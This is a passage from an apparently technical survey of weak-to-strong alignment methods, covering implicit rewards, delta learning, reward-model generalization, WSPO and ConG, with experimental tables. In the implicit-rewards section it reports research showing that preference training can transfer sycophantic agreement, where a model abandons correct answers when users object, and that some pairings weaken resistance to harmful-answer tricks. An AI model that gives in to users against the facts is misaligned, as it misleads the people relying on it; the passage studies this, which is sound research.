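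If the shift favours the wrong answer, the strong model is still more likely to give the right one as long as k is below log(3)/0.5, about 2.2. At k = 10, the probability of the right answer falls from 75% to 2%. Amplification applies the same exponent to errors as to improvements. Both extremes in the table occur in practice. Zhu and colleagues got good results in dialogue with γ = 0.1, which is k = 10, while Feng and colleagues' automatic controller keeps α between 0.5 and 2.5, so k is between 0.4 and 2. These values of k are not directly comparable, because a small model trained with a heavy penalty has small shifts, and a large k may only restore their scale.

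A difference of 0.5 is also small for a long solution, since over 2,000 tokens it takes an average of only 0.00025 per token. A difference of exactly zero must therefore be rare, and a small pair is more likely to produce noise on problems beyond its competence. Noise is worse than a difference of zero. Suppose that the difference is +0.5 on half of such problems and −0.5 on the other half, and that each problem has one right and one wrong response. The strong model's average accuracy falls from 75% to 74% at k = 1 and to 51% at k = 10. If each problem had very many right and wrong responses with the same spread of Δ, the noise would average out within each problem and accuracy would stay at 75%.

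Training only approximates these odds. Zhu and colleagues train the strong model to make γ times its own log-ratio match the small model's Δ on a fixed set of responses. If the match is perfect for two of those responses, the odds formula holds for that pair. If a pair includes a response outside the set, whether the formula holds depends on how the strong model generalizes.

### The delta learning hypothesis

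Experiments with text instead of log-probabilities also suggest that the difference between two responses can teach more than either response. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained students by DPO on pairs in which a weak model wrote the preferred response and an even weaker model wrote the rejected one. They hypothesize that in some natural pairs, the preferred response is no better than what the student can already produce, so fine-tuning on it does harm or at best doesn't help, yet preference training on the pair makes the student better than the preferred response.

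The idea came from a pilot study. Geng and colleagues took a public preference dataset, kept only the responses from models clearly weaker than Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model from Meta, and trained the larger Llama 3.1 8B on them. Training it to imitate the preferred responses lowered its average score on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, while using DPO to train it to prefer those responses to the rejected ones raised the average to 64.5.

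A toy experiment isolates the effect by defining quality as the number of sections with bold headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average. Fine-tuning it on responses with three sections reduced this to 4.4. Training it instead to prefer responses with three sections to those with two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the preference gave 1.1, and pairs with three sections on both sides left the average almost unchanged, at 6.1. The model learned whether to write more or fewer sections from pairs in which both responses had fewer than it usually wrote, but it did not learn where to stop, which would matter for any quality that can be overdone.

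Geng and colleagues then tested general quality. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer 50,000 prompts and trained it to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B, so it never saw a preferred answer better than its own. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, and its score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, rose from 83.7 to 84.2. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the drop after reversing the preference indicates that the gain came from the preference's direction.

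The largest experiment used Tülu 3, an openly documented chat model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had built their preference data by having GPT-4o judge responses from many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more. Geng and colleagues started from the same checkpoint and prompts, but took all preferred responses from one small model and all rejected responses from the next smaller model in its family. In the table, IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and AlpacaEval 2 compares its responses with those of another model.

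| Preference data | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 76.0 | 31.2 | 71.3 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 79.8 (66.2) | 39.9 (41.6) | 72.5 (44.2) | 15.8 (7.2) | 59.3 (45.8) |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 81.5 (75.7) | 40.9 (39.6) | 75.0 (76.5) | 24.9 (18.7) | 61.1 (55.5) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 83.4 (77.7) | 42.6 (63.1) | 78.6 (64.0) | 36.1 (17.8) | 63.4 (57.5) |
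| Original Tülu 3 data | 84.2 | 42.6 | 80.4 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

The figures in brackets are the scores of the model that wrote the preferred responses. The best small pair matched the original data on average. The improvements on MATH don't clearly support the hypothesis, because the student may just have learned from a better teacher. All three preferred models started out ahead of it, one with twice its score. The rise on GSM8K from 76.0 to 81.5 is stronger evidence because the preferred model scored below the student, though only by 0.3 points. The clearest cases are the smallest Qwen pair on GSM8K, where the student gained 3.8 points from a preferred model that scored almost 10 points lower, and the largest Qwen pair on IFEval, where it gained 7.3 points from one that scored 7.3 points lower.

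Geng and colleagues also trained the student on all 21 pairs of seven Qwen models. Gains grew with the quality gap between the paired models up to a gap of about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion one made it worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was lowering the probability of rejected responses that were much better than the student's own.

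The larger model in a pair can also be worse than the smaller one. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into harmful answers than the 1.5B model, and training on that pair reduced the student's average resistance to such tricks from 90.1 to 74.7. The larger model's weakness can't be the only cause, because resistance also fell, to 82.0, with the Llama pair, whose larger model is more resistant than its smaller one.

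### What the theorem proves

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, here a classifier that answers yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum of d inputs. The inputs are independent and normally distributed, and one ideal set of weights classifies every example correctly. A classifier's accuracy then depends only on the angle between its weights and the ideal ones. Let q₀, q₁ and q₂ be the cosines of this angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training makes the better teacher's answers more probable and the worse teacher's less probable. On average, this moves the student's weights along the difference between the two teachers' weights, each scaled to length one. The student improves at first if

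(q₁ − q₂)(1 − q₀²) − q₀ · s > 0

where s measures how far the errors in that difference line up with the student's own errors. The teachers don't have to be better than the student. One only has to be better than the other, and their errors must not reinforce the student's too much.

If the teachers are drawn at random with given accuracies, s is usually close to zero when d is large. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs help when there are more than 2,000 inputs. The proof also requires large batches and a limited number of small steps.

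The limit on steps matters because the student gets worse if it moves too far. If the errors of all three classifiers are unrelated, the same geometry shows that the 80% student can reach at most 80.2%, and that its accuracy then falls towards 57%, below both teachers, if it keeps moving in the same direction. The theorem establishes that the direction is right, but the possible gain in this example is tiny. Its assumption about random errors is also doubtful for language models, which learn from similar text and often make the same mistakes.

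### Later tests of delta learning

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, supports the practical recipe. Training one of these models further to imitate reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made it worse, but the same text became useful when the developers paired it with worse responses. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports more trouble with similar data. Its model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network. Training on the pairs at first lowered the model's accuracy. After the developers turned off the mechanisms that balance the load between experts, the training made responses more helpful without harming reasoning.

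Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, obtained much worse results. They trained a 1-billion-parameter student called OLMo2 on preference data from many models, ranked by a language model, and its average over four tests rose by 4.80 points. With responses from a single larger and a single smaller model, the average change across several such pairs was −0.14 points. Their explanation is that a fixed pair of models differs in style on every prompt. If a feature appears in a share p₁ of the preferred model's responses and p₂ of the rejected model's, then guessing the preferred response from that feature alone succeeds with probability

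½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|

If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the preferred response 70% of the time. More data from the same pair doesn't weaken the cue. Using more models partly reduced the problem for most students, even without a judge. Geng and colleagues saw no such failure, and the reason remains unclear. They had also tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, for which a single pair matched the original data, with an average of 55.0 compared with 54.8.

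### What carries over to implicit rewards

Delta learning and implicit rewards have the same mathematical form. Suppose that model C wrote one of two responses, a and b, and model R wrote the other. By Bayes' rule, the probability that C wrote a is

σ(log[p_C(a)/p_R(a)] − log[p_C(b)/p_R(b)])

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log(p_C/p_R) as the reward. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) points out that when DPO always prefers C's response, the reward that best explains the data is therefore the log-ratio of the two models. This has the same form as Δ, with C as the trained model, R as the reference, and 1/β in place of k. The formula also explains the runaway headings. The preferred responses always had three sections and the rejected ones two, so the ratio was infinite and the data imposed no limit.

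Because the form is the same, here too a log-ratio can point towards better responses even when both of its models are worse than the student. It can also transfer unwanted traits to the student. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They trained 15 students on pairs from different teachers, and the log-ratio of the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. When Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3 0.6B, which gives in much less often, wrote the rejected ones, the student's rate rose from about 12% to 35%. Reversing the labels reduced it to 0.6%. In the original dataset, only 11 examples had a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model giving in wrongly. Training on a small model's shift should transfer traits in the same way, including ones that nobody can see in individual responses.

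Implicit rewards have an advantage over delta learning here, though, because they compare two checkpoints of one small model. The checkpoints share a size, a vocabulary and almost all their training, so they should differ less in unrelated style than a 3-billion-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter model do.

Implicit rewards are in a worse position than delta learning on unfamiliar text. In delta learning, the weak models write the responses and the student learns from the difference between them. An implicit reward has to score text written by the strong model, which delta learning never tests. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) takes an intermediate approach. It uses the contrast between a small model before and after alignment to shape the text the small model generates, then trains the strong model on that text. It reports substantial gains for models with 7 and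 8 billion parameters using small models with 3 billion, but the small models still write the training text.

The successes of delta learning also don't require competence that the weak models lack. On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 1.5B answers 66% of the questions correctly and the 0.5B model 39%. If their mistakes were independent, the 1.5B model, whose responses are preferred, would be the correct one on 75% of the questions that exactly one of them got right. Preference labels on problems like these are mostly correct because the preferred model can solve most of them. On a problem that neither model ever solves, both responses are wrong, and the pair can at best show which wrong answer is better.

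## Whether implicit rewards can judge answers the small model could not write

Even if the small model never solves a problem, researchers can take a correct answer from another source and check whether Δ ranks it above a wrong one. This tests only how well the small model judges answers, before any student trains on its rewards.

### Pairwise accuracy

The usual measure of competence at judging is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response has the higher reward. A tie counts as half, so a reward that gave every response the same value would score 50%, the same as random guessing.

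Average accuracy can hide failures on the hard pairs, which are the ones that matter here. A judge that is right on 95% of easy pairs and 45% of hard ones scores 70% on an even mixture, even though it prefers the worse answer on most of the hard pairs. The strong model's target also depends on the size of the reward differences, which accuracy does not measure. Small tests are noisy as well. On 200 pairs, a judge that guesses at random will score between 43% and 57% in about 19 tests out of 20.

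### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models trained on the same preferences. They used the chat models Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. In each run, they trained on one of three preference datasets, then tested on unseen pairs from that dataset and on five others.

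On familiar data, the implicit and explicit rewards performed about equally well, scoring 76.7% and 76.6% when averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set. On unfamiliar data, the averages fell to 63.5% and 66.3%, and the explicit rewards scored higher in over 90% of the comparisons. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit rewards trailed there by 3 points on average and 7 at most. That average gap is much smaller than the drop from familiar to unfamiliar data, which was about 13 points for the implicit rewards and 10 for the explicit ones.

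In one of their tests, which resembles weak-to-strong training, Gemma 2B was used to score responses that the larger Llama 3 8B had written to prompts of a familiar kind. The implicit reward again did worse than the explicit one. It was also less useful for training. When Gemma 2B generated new responses and trained on the best and worst of each batch, two rounds with the explicit reward raised its win rate against GPT-4 from 10.1% to 13.9%, compared with only 11.1% with the implicit reward.

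### Judging without generating

A natural explanation, which Lin and colleagues mention as a conjecture from earlier work, is that a model used as an implicit reward has to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them, and writing is often harder. If this were right, an implicit reward would struggle on the problems at issue here, those whose solutions the small model cannot write.

Razin and colleagues argue in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, with a proof and an experiment, that a model's implicit reward can judge answers the model could almost never write. The proof constructs a new model from the reference model by multiplying the probabilities of only the correct responses by exp(δ/β), then rescaling. Every correct response then has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one. But the total probability of a correct response grows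 by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), so if the reference model almost never succeeded, the new model may still almost never succeed. The theorem shows that such a model exists, but leaves open whether training would find it.

In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, a small model learned to judge answers that it failed to write. The answers were Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in large networks. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid route and one invalid ordering of the points. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked the valid route above the invalid ordering in 99.3% of pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. When asked to write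 a route for each of the 1,200 networks, the model produced no valid ones. Because it made only one attempt per network, its true average success rate could be as high as 0.25% at 95% confidence.

This is good evidence that a model's implicit reward can judge answers far better than the model can write them. But the training data included correct answers that the model could not have produced, which the researchers had because they built each network around a valid route. A small model trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts would have had no successes to learn from. The experiment is therefore more encouraging about small models that learn from preferences over other writers' responses than about those that learn mathematics by trial and error.

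The task also favoured the implicit reward. Checking a route means looking up ten links in the prompt, and a sum over tokens suits this because each token's log-ratio can register one missing link. The networks had about 17 of 45 possible links, so if the invalid orderings were random, about six of their ten links would have been missing. By contrast, a wrong proof may contain a single mistake whose effect appears much later. The test networks were also the same size as the training networks, so the experiment did not test whether the reward carries over from easy problems to harder ones.

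### How training on one wording affects another

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on exact wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from a hidden representation, the list of numbers the network uses to encode a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one answer usually raises the scores of its paraphrases. An implicit reward is computed from token probabilities, which must add up to one. Raising the probability of "yes" therefore lowers the probability of the words that could replace it, and its synonyms are among the most likely of those words.

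The formula for a single training step makes this exact. Suppose the step raises token v at one position. Its effect on the log-probability of token w at another position is proportional to the similarity of the two positions' hidden representations, multiplied by

ρ = [1 if w = v, otherwise 0] − p(w) − q(v) + Σ p · q

p and q are the model's next-token distributions at the positions of v and w, respectively, and the sum runs over all tokens. The formula assumes that training does not change the hidden representations.

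If the model gives 50% to "yes", 40% to "certainly" and the rest to many rare words at both positions, the sum is about 0.41. For "yes", ρ = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.41 = +0.41. For "certainly", it is −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.41 = −0.49, and for a rare, unrelated word it is about −0.09. Rewarding "yes" therefore lowers "certainly" more than it lowers an unrelated word. Penalizing a rejected answer has the opposite effect and can raise its paraphrases.

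A second theorem covers an extreme case of this, in which hidden representations stay fixed, every training response is a single token, and both kinds of reward model can fit the training pairs perfectly. If the learning rate is small enough, an implicit reward has exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens that never appeared as responses in training, however long training lasts. Each step changes only the final-layer weights of the tokens in the training pairs, so the difference between the logits of any two other tokens does not change. Their log-ratios stay equal, and the implicit reward scores them as a tie. An explicit reward model can rank such pairs correctly if good and bad answers have well-separated representations.

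Real training changes the representations, and a long mathematical solution consists mostly of tokens that appeared in the model's training data. The theorem therefore describes a mechanism but is of little use for predicting accuracy in practice.

### A right answer in unfamiliar words

The question "Is 221 prime?" shows how this can affect a sum of log-ratios. The right answer is no, because 221 = 13 × 17. Suppose training made the small model favour answers beginning "The answer is" and lean slightly towards "no" on this question. The probabilities in the table are invented.

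| Response | First word, before → after | Last word, before → after | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is no" (right) | 0.20 → 0.60 (+1.10) | 0.50 → 0.60 (+0.18) | +1.28 |
| "The answer is yes" (wrong) | 0.20 → 0.60 (+1.10) | 0.50 → 0.40 (−0.22) | +0.88 |
| "Thirteen divides it" (right) | 0.010 → 0.005 (−0.69) | unchanged (0.00) | −0.69 |

All the words in between keep their probabilities. The small model has some competence on this question, since it ranks "no" above "yes" when both come in the familiar form. But it ranks "Thirteen divides it" last, though that answer is also right and gives the reason. Training multiplied the odds of the familiar wrong answer against "Thirteen divides it" by 4.8, and at k = 1 the odds formula would multiply a strong model's odds by the same factor.

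A strong model usually writes its right and wrong answers in a similar style, so the effect of the shared wording cancels when their rewards are compared. The effect may not cancel, and may distort the comparison, when the right solution needs an unusual step and the wrong one follows a routine. This is probably more common in hard problems than in easy ones.

### Tests with reworded responses

Razin and colleagues tested the effect in a simple case by training four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. The preferred replies included "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones included "My judgement: no". Implicit and explicit rewards both reached 100% accuracy on these wordings. On paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit rewards stayed at 100%, but the implicit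 rewards fell to 2%.

A score of 2% is much stranger than 50%, because it means the implicit rewards were consistently higher for disagreement. However, the test used only two new wordings on each side, or four combinations. The result shows that training can reverse a judgement on a paraphrase, but gives little idea of how often this happens.

In the larger experiments, the researchers trained six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, either on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat preferences, or on 1,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions from RewardMATH. For testing, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase or translate the chat responses, and they also used tests from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The table gives average pairwise accuracy in per cent.

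| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat (UltraFeedback) | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | The same responses, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| Chat | The same responses, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Code (RewardBench) | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 97.1 | 97.2 |
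| Mathematics | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Code (RewardBench) | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| Mathematics | Chat (UltraFeedback) | 48.7 | 47.5 |

The chat results only partly support the explanation. Paraphrasing lowered test scores by nearly the same amount for explicit reward models (6.5 points) and implicit ones (6.7 points), and translation into French lowered the explicit models' scores more. The implicit models were already about 10 points behind on the original test. Razin and colleagues reply that new chat responses are a kind of rewording, because they share the structure of the training responses but use different words. That is plausible, but these figures don't establish it.

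Implicit rewards trained on one set of mathematics pairs scored 97.2% on new pairs from that set but 51.5% on another set, where explicit ones scored 98.8%. High accuracy on familiar mathematics pairs is therefore weak evidence that an implicit reward tracks correctness. Implicit rewards trained on chat, with no mathematics pairs deliberately included, did better on the second set, at 73.7%. One possible reason is that the right and wrong solutions in that set also differ in style, which a judge could exploit without following the mathematics.

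Implicit rewards also did better than explicit ones on code after either kind of training, so they don't always generalize worse. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open, but they did rule out two other possible causes of the usual gap. The gap remained when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and when they computed the explicit reward from the representations of all the tokens instead of only the last token.

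The researchers also trained the same models as a third kind of judge, which answers "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. After training on RewardMATH, these judges scored 91.8% on the second mathematics set, where the implicit rewards were near chance. The models could therefore distinguish right from wrong solutions there, but their policy shift did not reflect this. This is the opposite of the case where Δ ranks solutions correctly but the model cannot recognize the correct ones when asked.

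All these implicit rewards came from preference training on at most 2,000 pairs. Reinforcement learning trains a small model on many thousands of its own attempts, which include right answers in more varied wording, so the model's shift may depend less on particular words. The shift may also depend on wording in a different way, because the attempts are all in the small model's phrasing, not the strong model's.

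### Whether confidence marks the edge of competence

If a judge made most of its mistakes in rankings it was uncertain about, one could discard those rankings and keep the rest. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) tried this with small annotators in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. The annotators were explicit reward models, so the results are only indirect evidence about implicit rewards.

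An annotator trained on 30% of a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness labeled the other 70%. A larger model then learned from these labels by DPO. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored the larger model's response above one from the same model before preference training, averaged over three versions of the data.

| Labels for training the larger model | OPT, 125 million → 1.3 billion | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion → 7 billion |
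|---|---|---|
| Human labels, all pairs | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Annotator's labels, all pairs | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Annotator's labels, most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |

So the confident labels of a model with 125 million parameters were more useful than human labels on more than three times as many pairs. Keeping every pair but giving it a weight worked better still. The weight was

C = 2 · (σ(difference in score) − ½)

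which runs from 0 for a tie to 1 for complete confidence. Averaged over four sets of preferences, the weighted method scored 68.8% for OPT and 70.6% for Qwen, against 66.4% and 65.1% for training on human labels for the whole dataset, including the part used to train the annotator. The human labels won one of the eight comparisons. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The annotators' labels matched the human labels on only about 65% of pairs. Their confident labels may have been right more often, or the confident pairs may have been easy ones, in which the responses differ so clearly that any competent labeller would agree. Training on human labels for the same confident pairs would help separate these explanations, but the human-label result in the table comes from training on all pairs.

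Examples from Afzali and colleagues suggest that low confidence can mean the two responses are similar in quality. In one pair with a confidence of 0.03, both responses were "You're welcome." In another, at 0.06, both helped a user who wanted to steal money. An annotator can also be highly confident when neither response addresses the request. One had a confidence of 0.9999 about two such replies to someone who wanted to avoid paying taxes. These are a few hand-picked disagreements with human labellers, but they give no reason to treat confidence as a measure of competence.

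With an implicit reward, familiar wording alone can also produce a large difference. In the example of 221, the correct ranking of "no" above "yes" would have a confidence of 0.20 by this formula. The mistaken ranking of "The answer is yes" above "Thirteen divides it" would have 0.66, so weighting by confidence would favour the mistake. Confidence would show where the small model's competence ends only if differences in Δ shrank towards zero on problems it cannot judge, and nothing in the training ensures that they do.

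### Size and difficulty

The most important measurement here is how accurately implicit rewards distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, broken down by the small model's size and the problem's difficulty. None of these three papers reports results by difficulty.

The evidence on model size comes mostly from chat. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, implicit rewards averaged 60.3% accuracy on unfamiliar data with Gemma 2B and 66.1% with Gemma 7B, while explicit rewards averaged 64.0% and 67.5%, so the gap was smaller for the larger model. For much smaller models, Afzali and colleagues report that annotators trained by DPO agreed with human labels on 54% of pairs, or 55% with supervised fine-tuning first, compared with 65% for explicit annotators. It isn't clear that these DPO figures measure Δ, because the paper describes the score in one place as the probability of a response and in another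 as its log-ratio to the reference. The explicit annotators' average accuracy rose only from 62.5% at 0.5 billion parameters to 65.7% at 7 billion.

Lin and colleagues report reasoning results only for Gemma 2B trained on chat preferences. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, its implicit reward scored 73.6%, 65.0% and 71.7% with three different training sets, and the corresponding explicit reward models scored 62.0%, 70.3% and 83.0%. Sun and colleagues' judges learned from easy mathematics and helped on harder problems, but they were explicit reward models. The results on the second mathematics set show that an implicit reward from the same data can behave very differently. An implicit reward that ranks 74% of reasoning pairs correctly may do so on easy and hard problems alike, or only on problems that the small model could nearly have solved itself.

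## Evidence from chat alignment: style, refusals and amplified gains

Researchers have trained several chat models on small models' policy shifts, and most of the chat models improved. The researchers usually measured improvement by having another language model pick the better of two responses. Style as well as substance affects these judgments, so the main difficulty is working out what the chat models learned.

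### Weak-to-strong preference optimization

Zhu and colleagues presented weak-to-strong preference optimization, or WSPO, at the ICLR 2025 conference. It trains the strong model by regression, with the loss

loss = average of [γ · Δ_strong(y | x) − Δ_small(y | x)]²

Δ_small is the small model's policy shift on a response. Δ_strong is the corresponding shift for the strong model, its current log-probability minus its log-probability before training. The average is over a fixed set of prompts and responses, so the strong model doesn't have to generate responses during training. The method also doesn't use an explicit reward model.

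At γ = 0.1, the loss is zero when the strong model's shift is ten times the small model's. If the small model's training made a response e² ≈ 7 times as likely, the strong model's training should make it e²⁰ ≈ 485 million times as likely. For a 300-token response with an average token probability of 0.40, this only requires raising that average to about 0.43.

The exact target, described in the first section, also has a normalizer:

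Δ_strong(y | x) = Δ_small(y | x)/γ − log Z′(x)

WSPO drops the last term, which is infeasible to compute and doesn't affect how the target ranks responses to the same prompt. The term cancels in DPO, but WSPO uses one response at a time, so it trains the strong model to match a target that may be off by a constant.

If the two models had the same reference, Z′ would be exactly 1 at γ = 1, and dropping it would change nothing. At γ = 0.1 it could be enormous. In the first section's example with two possible responses, training raised the right answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.649. Multiplying that shift in log-probability by ten, without a normalizer, would give the right answer a "probability" of about 26,000. The problem is harder to see with long responses, because each one has a tiny probability and a training set contains very few of the possible ones. But the strong model cannot match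 the unnormalized target everywhere, so what it learns may depend on which responses the training set contains.

### What the students gained

Zhu and colleagues' experiment on summary length confirms that WSPO works, but any model can learn a surface habit like length, so the experiment doesn't test competence. WSPO also worked well in their experiment on dialogues where people had chosen the more helpful or more harmless reply, but this kind of preference score doesn't separate better answers from better refusals.

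The main experiments used Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts from real conversations. A judge model compares each response with one from a fixed reference model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons won. The small models in this table had all been trained with DPO.

| Small model | Strong model | Arena-Hard before | Arena-Hard after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | Qwen2 7B, chat version | 39.70 | 49.60 |
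| Qwen2 1.5B | Qwen2 7B, pretrained only | 5.30 | 29.00 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | Qwen2 7B, chat version | 39.70 | 45.00 |
| Llama 1B | Llama 8B | 48.30 | 57.20 |

The last two rows matter most because DPO had not visibly improved those small models. It did not improve the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score, yet that model's shift gave the strong model about half the gain that the larger supervisor's shift did. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 12.60 to 11.20 under DPO, while its shift raised the 8-billion-parameter model by 8.9 points. The fall may be noise, since Arena-Hard scores often have error margins of 2 or 3 points, but it gives no evidence that the small model improved.

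Part of the contrast arises because a win rate moves more easily near 50% than near 10%. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 0.36 in log-odds, and the same improvement would have raised the small model's win rate from 12.6% to 17.1%, only 4.5 points. The difference is still clear, since the large model improved and the small one did not.

Zhu and colleagues do not explain this amplification. DPO may have taught the small model to attempt fuller answers, which it filled with mistakes, while the larger model had the knowledge to complete them correctly. This would fit a reasoning habit, a choice among answers the larger model already had, or a change of style that judges reward only when the content is sound.

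On any of these explanations, the small model's competence at generating responses did not limit the student. The results are much weaker evidence about its competence at judging them, because a win rate for its own responses can't show whether its Δ ranked other models' responses correctly. A model can learn to rank responses without learning to write better ones, and the small model learned its rankings in DPO from annotated preference data, which contained judgements it had not made itself.

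Zhu and colleagues also successfully trained the strong model on the responses that the annotators had rejected. Imitating those responses should have made the model worse, so it was evidently learning from the number attached to each one. This supports the argument that a model can learn something from a shift that it would not learn from the text itself.

The method did much worse when Zhu and colleagues used a different shift, the difference between a small pretrained model and its released chat version. The strong model then scored only between 7.70 and 9.30, even though this shift includes far more training than a round of DPO. Liu and colleagues had used the same kind of shift to close most of the gap to a chat model, but they used a 7-billion-parameter pair and adjusted the strong model's logits during generation. The information may therefore be present in the shift but hard to transfer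 by regression over a fixed set of responses.

### A control with the strong model's own shift

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the student could do without a small supervisor by learning from its own alignment shift, multiplied by ten. They ran DPO on the 7-billion-parameter model itself, then trained a fresh copy on the resulting shift at γ = 0.1. The copy scored 15.30, compared with 27.70 from the same judge when the shift came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

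Amplification alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, but this doesn't show that the smaller model was the better supervisor. At γ = 1, the larger model's own shift would reproduce the larger model after DPO, so γ = 0.1 multiplies a change that was already the right size by ten. The small model's shift may have been smaller on the same responses, or spread differently over them, in which case the same γ would move the student a different distance. A fairer control would use the best γ for each supervisor, or compare the students at the same KL divergence from their starting points.

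### Length, style and the judge

Judge models often prefer longer responses regardless of quality, and headings, lists and bold type can also sway them. AlpacaEval 2, a set of about 805 varied prompts, therefore reports a length-controlled win rate beside the raw one. It estimates how the difference in length affects the judge's choice, then recalculates the win rate without that effect. Suppose the log-odds that the judge prefers a model are 1.0, with 0.2 from better content and 0.8 from greater length. The raw win rate is then 73%, and the length-controlled rate is 55%. Arena-Hard has a similar style-controlled score, which also adjusts for formatting.

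These corrections adjust only for the features they measure. A confident tone or a plausible but false detail can still raise a judge's score. Longer answers are also sometimes more useful, and correcting for length may remove that real advantage. In AlpacaEval 2, the usual judge is a version of GPT-4 that also generated the reference responses against which it compares other models' responses.

Zhu and colleagues report that WSPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 47.04 on AlpacaEval 2, so length alone cannot explain its success. A later method allows a closer comparison because its developers report raw and length-controlled scores on both benchmarks, before and after training.

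### Contrastive Weak-to-Strong Generalization

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, a paper at the ICML 2026 conference, introduces a method called ConG. As the small model writes training text for the strong one, ConG scores every candidate token by

log π_trained − (1 − α) · log π_ref

where both probabilities come from the small model and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1, this is ordinary writing by the trained model. Smaller values penalize tokens that the reference model already favoured.

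For example, suppose the trained model gives one token a probability of 0.4 and another 0.3, while the reference gives them 0.4 and 0.1. The trained model on its own would choose the first. At α = 0.5, the two tokens score 0.4/√0.4 = 0.63 and 0.3/√0.1 = 0.95 before taking logarithms, so ConG chooses the second, which training made three times as likely. ConG discards any token whose probability under the trained model is less than a tenth of the highest, so that it doesn't choose a very unlikely token just because its ratio is large.

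The strong model first learns to imitate the resulting text. It then writes its own response to each prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the small model's text to that response. The table covers pairs of chat models from the same family.

| Benchmark and score | Small model after DPO | Strong model before | Strong model after ConG | Strong model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 2.5, 3B to 7B** | | | | |
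| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 34.9 | 30.2 | 51.9 | +21.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 29.4 | 32.3 | 43.0 | +10.7 |
| Arena-Hard, raw | 44.3 | 40.1 | 61.2 | +21.1 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 42.4 | 38.3 | 54.5 | +16.2 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3 8B** | | | | |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 34.8 | 28.1 | 41.2 | +13.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 31.4 | 28.1 | 38.3 | +10.2 |
| Arena-Hard, raw | 29.3 | 25.2 | 43.3 | +18.1 |
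| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 29.8 | 24.7 | 43.6 | +18.9 |

Length control halves the Qwen model's gain on AlpacaEval 2, and style control removes about a quarter of its gain on Arena-Hard. Under the same controls, the Llama model keeps most of its gain on AlpacaEval 2 and all of it on Arena-Hard. Length and style therefore explain some of the Qwen model's improvement but little of the Llama model's.

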